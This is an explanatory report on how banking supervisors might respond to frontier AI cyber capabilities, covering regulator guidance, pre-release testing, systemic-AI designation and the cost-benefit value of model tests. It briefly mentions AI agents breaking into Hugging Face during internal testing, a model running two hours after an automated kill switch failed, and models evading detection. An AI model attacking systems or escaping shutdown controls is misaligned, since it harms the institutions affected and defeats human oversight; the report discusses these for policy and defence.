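In their joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA did not name any model. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, to deal with old systems that vendors no longer support, and to fix more vulnerabilities and fix them faster. They also told firms to keep track of open-source software, consider automated defences and check their insurance. They explained in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Business Quarter reports that the UK regulators' November consultation on cyber risk also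 clarifies existing requirements without adding any.

This advice stays useful when a developer releases another model. It also covers untested models and criminals who simply guess a password. A supervisor who insisted on a full assessment first might finish it just as the next model came out.

However, a bank choosing between patching in five days and patching in one needs to know how quickly an attacker could build an exploit, and that depends on the models. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier models allow attacks at machine scale and speed, which is a judgement about capability. A rough judgement is enough for this purpose, and a supervisor can get one from AISI's published reports. Crisanto and colleagues don't think supervisors can ignore the models either, since they want authorities to invest in expertise.

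### Acting before a release

A bank that needs five days to patch a payment system can't finish before an attacker who needs 12 hours to exploit it, however hard its supervisor pushes. Some officials therefore want governments to act earlier, to give defenders a head start or keep dangerous capabilities from attackers.

*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), dated 28 August, called for steps to support the safe and responsible release of frontier AI models worldwide. The Hindustan Times reports that Bailey warned that many countries have no established procedures for overseeing how companies develop, release and deploy these models. He added that differences in countries' laws, cyber skills and ability to recover could create vulnerabilities, because an incident in one country can spread through shared suppliers. A supervisor cannot remove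 those differences by making its own banks patch faster.

Bailey's inclusion of development matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied. In another incident, on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

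Bailey proposes this alongside patching and recovery. In the same letter, he told firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He also seems to care more about testing than legislation. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reports his view that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation.

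It is less clear who would exercise that control. The Financial Stability Board (2026) promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In October Bailey told the G20 that safe adoption of AI in the financial system would feature prominently in the FSB's work next year, according to ABC Color's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026). The FSB's members can supervise that adoption, but not when a developer releases a model.

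Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* reports that the United States could do the most because Anthropic and OpenAI are American, but that President Trump has rejected global oversight of the country's AI companies. Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale* reports that when Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for international testing in November, he asked other countries to take part regardless of their views on multilateralism.

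Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a way around American reluctance in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing before release and independent audits. This would give those countries some influence over companies that want to sell to them. It would have less effect on open-weight models, which people can download anyway. If a developer refused the terms, banks in those countries would lose a defensive tool that attackers elsewhere could still use.

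### Caps, charges and designation

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required the largest banks to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt everyone else. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes similar rules for AI developers. A developer whose failure or compromise could have wide effects would be classed as a "Systemically Important AI Institution" and face stricter requirements.

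Mehta would base the requirements partly on a score for how much damage a model could do:

score = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose a model has 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1. Its score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises to 40, although the model itself is no better. A higher score means tighter controls, such as isolating the model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or requiring more audits.

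Mehta's scheme also puts tighter controls on models that experts have tested less. It counts the hours testers have spent attacking a model and gives more weight to hours from independent testers with good access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour spent using it as an ordinary customer would. He describes these weights as placeholders, so the scheme needs to be tried out before a regulator could apply it as a rule.

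The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, including for testing. It could therefore have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not restrict a criminal who uses a model already on sale, because Mehta leaves released products for a later phase. The proposal requires more knowledge of models than any other approach here, because a regulator would need figures for computing power, autonomy and testing to set the controls.

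Nagaraj and Lee warn of the danger of many AI agents sharing one model, and recommend limiting dependence on a single model before something goes wrong. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the part of the risk that the agents share. Their argument rests partly on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action in time, so it is weaker for payments that a bank can hold or reverse.

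A cap on shared dependence could make faults more frequent but limit how many banks each one affects. Suppose 20 banks all use one model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If they split equally among four models with the same 1% chance, the chance of at least one fault would rise to about 4%, but each fault would affect five banks instead of 20. That may be better for the financial system. The cap would not help if all four models had the same weakness, and Mehta warns that a trick for bypassing one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. It also would not stop an outsider from attacking the banks with a different model.

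The case for a charge rests on Nagaraj and Lee's finding that firms spend too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. For example, a safeguard might cost a bank £10 million, save it £6 million in expected losses and save other banks £9 million. The bank would not buy it, even though the total benefit is £15 million. A charge of more than £4 million for going without the safeguard would make buying it the less expensive option. To set the charge, a supervisor needs to know how far a failure would spread, which depends at least as much on the connections between banks as on the model.

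### The case that the danger is oversold

Sceptics have good evidence. The published tests of frontier models do not include a security team trying to stop the attack, past cyber incidents have not brought down the financial system, and developers can profit from fear of their products. According to Crisanto and colleagues, some large financial institutions see a potentially systemic threat, while others think their existing risk management can handle it. If the second group is right, rushing to respond to each new model could divert money from replacing old systems and fixing weak passwords.

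Some of the best-known sceptical remarks are not about whether knowing more about models would change what supervisors should do. Fladgate reports that Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" at the UN General Assembly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or using rules to keep out competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that developers already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

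Ferguson could be right even if the danger is real, because a company can use a real danger to shut out its rivals. Zuckerberg's argument is about whether developers need to coordinate. Only Trump denied the danger, and he was talking about AI safety warnings in general, not attacks on banks.

AISI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in also make it hard to attribute all the alarm to marketing. In September, OpenAI cancelled a product launch over safety concerns. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, although "moderate" covers a wide range. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that a model can cause a banking crisis. Whether that is a reason to do nothing depends on how burdensome precautions would be.

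### What a test result is worth

Suppose a developer releases a model, and a supervisor has to decide whether to order emergency patching that would cost banks £40 million in total. If the model is much more capable than earlier ones, the patching averts a loss of £500 million, but otherwise the money is wasted.

Patching costs £40 million, while doing nothing costs £500 million if there is a real step up. The supervisor should therefore order the patching if it puts the chance of a real step up above 8%. At 30%, for example, doing nothing would cost £150 million on average.

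With perfect knowledge, the supervisor would order the patching only in the 30% of cases that needed it, at an average cost of £12 million instead of £40 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth £28 million. A real test is worth less, and it is worth nothing for this decision if no possible result could bring the supervisor's estimate below 8%, because the supervisor would order the patching whatever the result.

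A fairly good test can be worthless in this way. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, both for models that are a real step up and for those that aren't. After a reassuring result, the chance of a real step up is still 9.7%, so the banks should patch. If the test is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 4.5% and they don't need to patch.

The value of the same tests changes if the response is more expensive. Suppose banks have to switch off services for several days, which brings the total cost to £200 million:

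| | Response costs £40 million | Response costs £200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Acting pays above | 8% | 40% |
| Best choice at 30%, with no test | Act | Wait |
| Value of perfect knowledge | £28 million | £90 million |
| Value of a test that is right 90% of the time | £11 million | £67 million |
| Value of a test that is right 80% of the time | Nothing | £44 million |

The argument that the remedy is the same whatever the model therefore holds for cheap precautions but not for expensive ones, where even a mediocre test can be worth paying for. Even a sceptic who puts the chance of a real step up at 5% should want a good test. They would not order the £40 million of patching, but perfect knowledge would still be worth £23 million to them because it would reveal the rare case in which they were wrong.

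Information also has to arrive in time. Suppose each week without patching costs £50 million if the model is a real step up. If the chance of that is 30%, waiting a week for perfect knowledge costs £15 million on average, which leaves £13 million of the knowledge's value. Waiting two weeks costs £30 million, which is more than the knowledge is worth, so the banks would have done better to start patching at once. AISI published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after release. Testing before release avoids this cost, which is a good argument for the early access that Bailey wants.

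The least realistic assumption is that a real step up always leads to the loss. If it did so only one time in ten, acting would be worthwhile only if the probability of a real step up were above 80%. Perfect knowledge of the model would then be worth £3 million, while knowing whether attackers would get through would be worth almost £14 million. In that case, a supervisor should spend more on finding out about the banks than about the model.

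### Decisions that depend on the model

How long to delay a model's release depends partly on how long patching takes and what other models can do. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that banks use, and vendors need 30 days to write patches and banks another ten to install them. A 40-day delay would spare the banks most of the exposure. If a public model can already find the same flaws, the delay protects nobody. A long delay also loses its value as open-weight models catch up.

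Supervisors don't decide when a model comes out, but they can tell the government how long banks need to prepare, which the developer doesn't know. A model can also be released in stages. Crisanto and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suggested combining tests before release with gradual deployment and the ability to pause or reverse it. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

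Who should get early access depends on what the model is good at. If it is best at finding flaws in source code, the makers of widely used software should come first, because one fix protects all their customers. If it is best at moving through networks, the operators of payment systems have more to learn from it. Each extra participant also adds some risk of a leak. If every organisation with access has a 0.1% chance each month of letting the model leak, the chance of a leak is about 5% a month with 50 organisations and 14% with 150. That risk may be acceptable if the model is a small advance on what attackers already have, but not if it is a large one.

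**When to suspend routine inspections.** The ECB has already eased some of its routine work so that banks could concentrate on their defences. This makes sense if a new model finds many flaws that banks must fix urgently. If the model is little better than the last one, the supervisor loses information about other risks, such as bad lending, and gains nothing. A supervisor could suspend inspections for six weeks and extend the pause only if banks' records show that they are still working through urgent patches.

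**How severe a stress scenario to set.** The Bank of England's 2027 stress test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector restore services after disruption involving frontier AI. Bailey asks for "more severe scenarios" in his letter, but the right kind of severity depends on what the models can do. The test should simulate an attacker breaking into many banks on the same morning if the models are fast but easy to detect, or quietly altering account records for three months if they can stay hidden.

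Preparing for one of these scenarios could leave a bank badly unprepared for the other. A bank that has practised rebuilding from empty machines may cope well with the sudden attack, but after the hidden one, all its recent backups might contain false records, and it would have to work out which payments were real. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evading detection than its predecessor is a reason to make the sudden attack the main scenario for now. If a later model did better on that test, that would be a reason to switch to the hidden attack.

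### What mistakes cost

A supervisor that does too little leaves banks open to losses it could have prevented, but the harm from doing too much is easier to overlook. According to Wealth Professional, Bailey cautioned in his letter to the G20 that more vulnerabilities and faster patching could themselves cause problems if testing and recovery did not adapt safely. In May, the UK authorities likewise told firms to fix vulnerabilities faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". But according to Martin, the NCSC has warned that slow patching can cause disruption too.

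The example above left out the risk of an outage. Suppose each round of emergency patching has a 2% chance of causing one that costs £1 billion. That raises the expected cost of acting by £20 million to £60 million, and the threshold from 8% to 12%. The supervisor should still act at 30%. But if six models a year prompted the same response, the expected cost would be £360 million, and on average about four of the six rounds would prove unnecessary. Banks might then be slower to respond to the next warning, which could be justified.

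Supervisors can make it easier for banks to patch software promptly by letting them close services briefly for maintenance. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association that Crisanto and colleagues cite, wants authorities to treat planned downtime for patching as a sign of responsible security rather than an operational failure. The suggestion is sensible, even though banks have an interest in asking for leniency. A bank that expects criticism for closing its app for two hours on a Sunday may put off the patch until the next scheduled maintenance.

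A warning can also do harm. Bailey wrote that frontier AI "could undermine market confidence system-wide", partly because firms rely on so few technology suppliers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). An official who names a vulnerable supplier may cause some of that loss of confidence before any attack, and also tells attackers where to look. False reassurance is harmful too, because customers will be less likely to believe the supervisor in a real crisis.

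Supervisors can limit the damage by telling different people different things at different times. Banks that run the vulnerable software need to be told the details privately on the first day. The public usually doesn't need to know until a patch is in place, unless people can do something useful sooner, such as keeping some cash at home.
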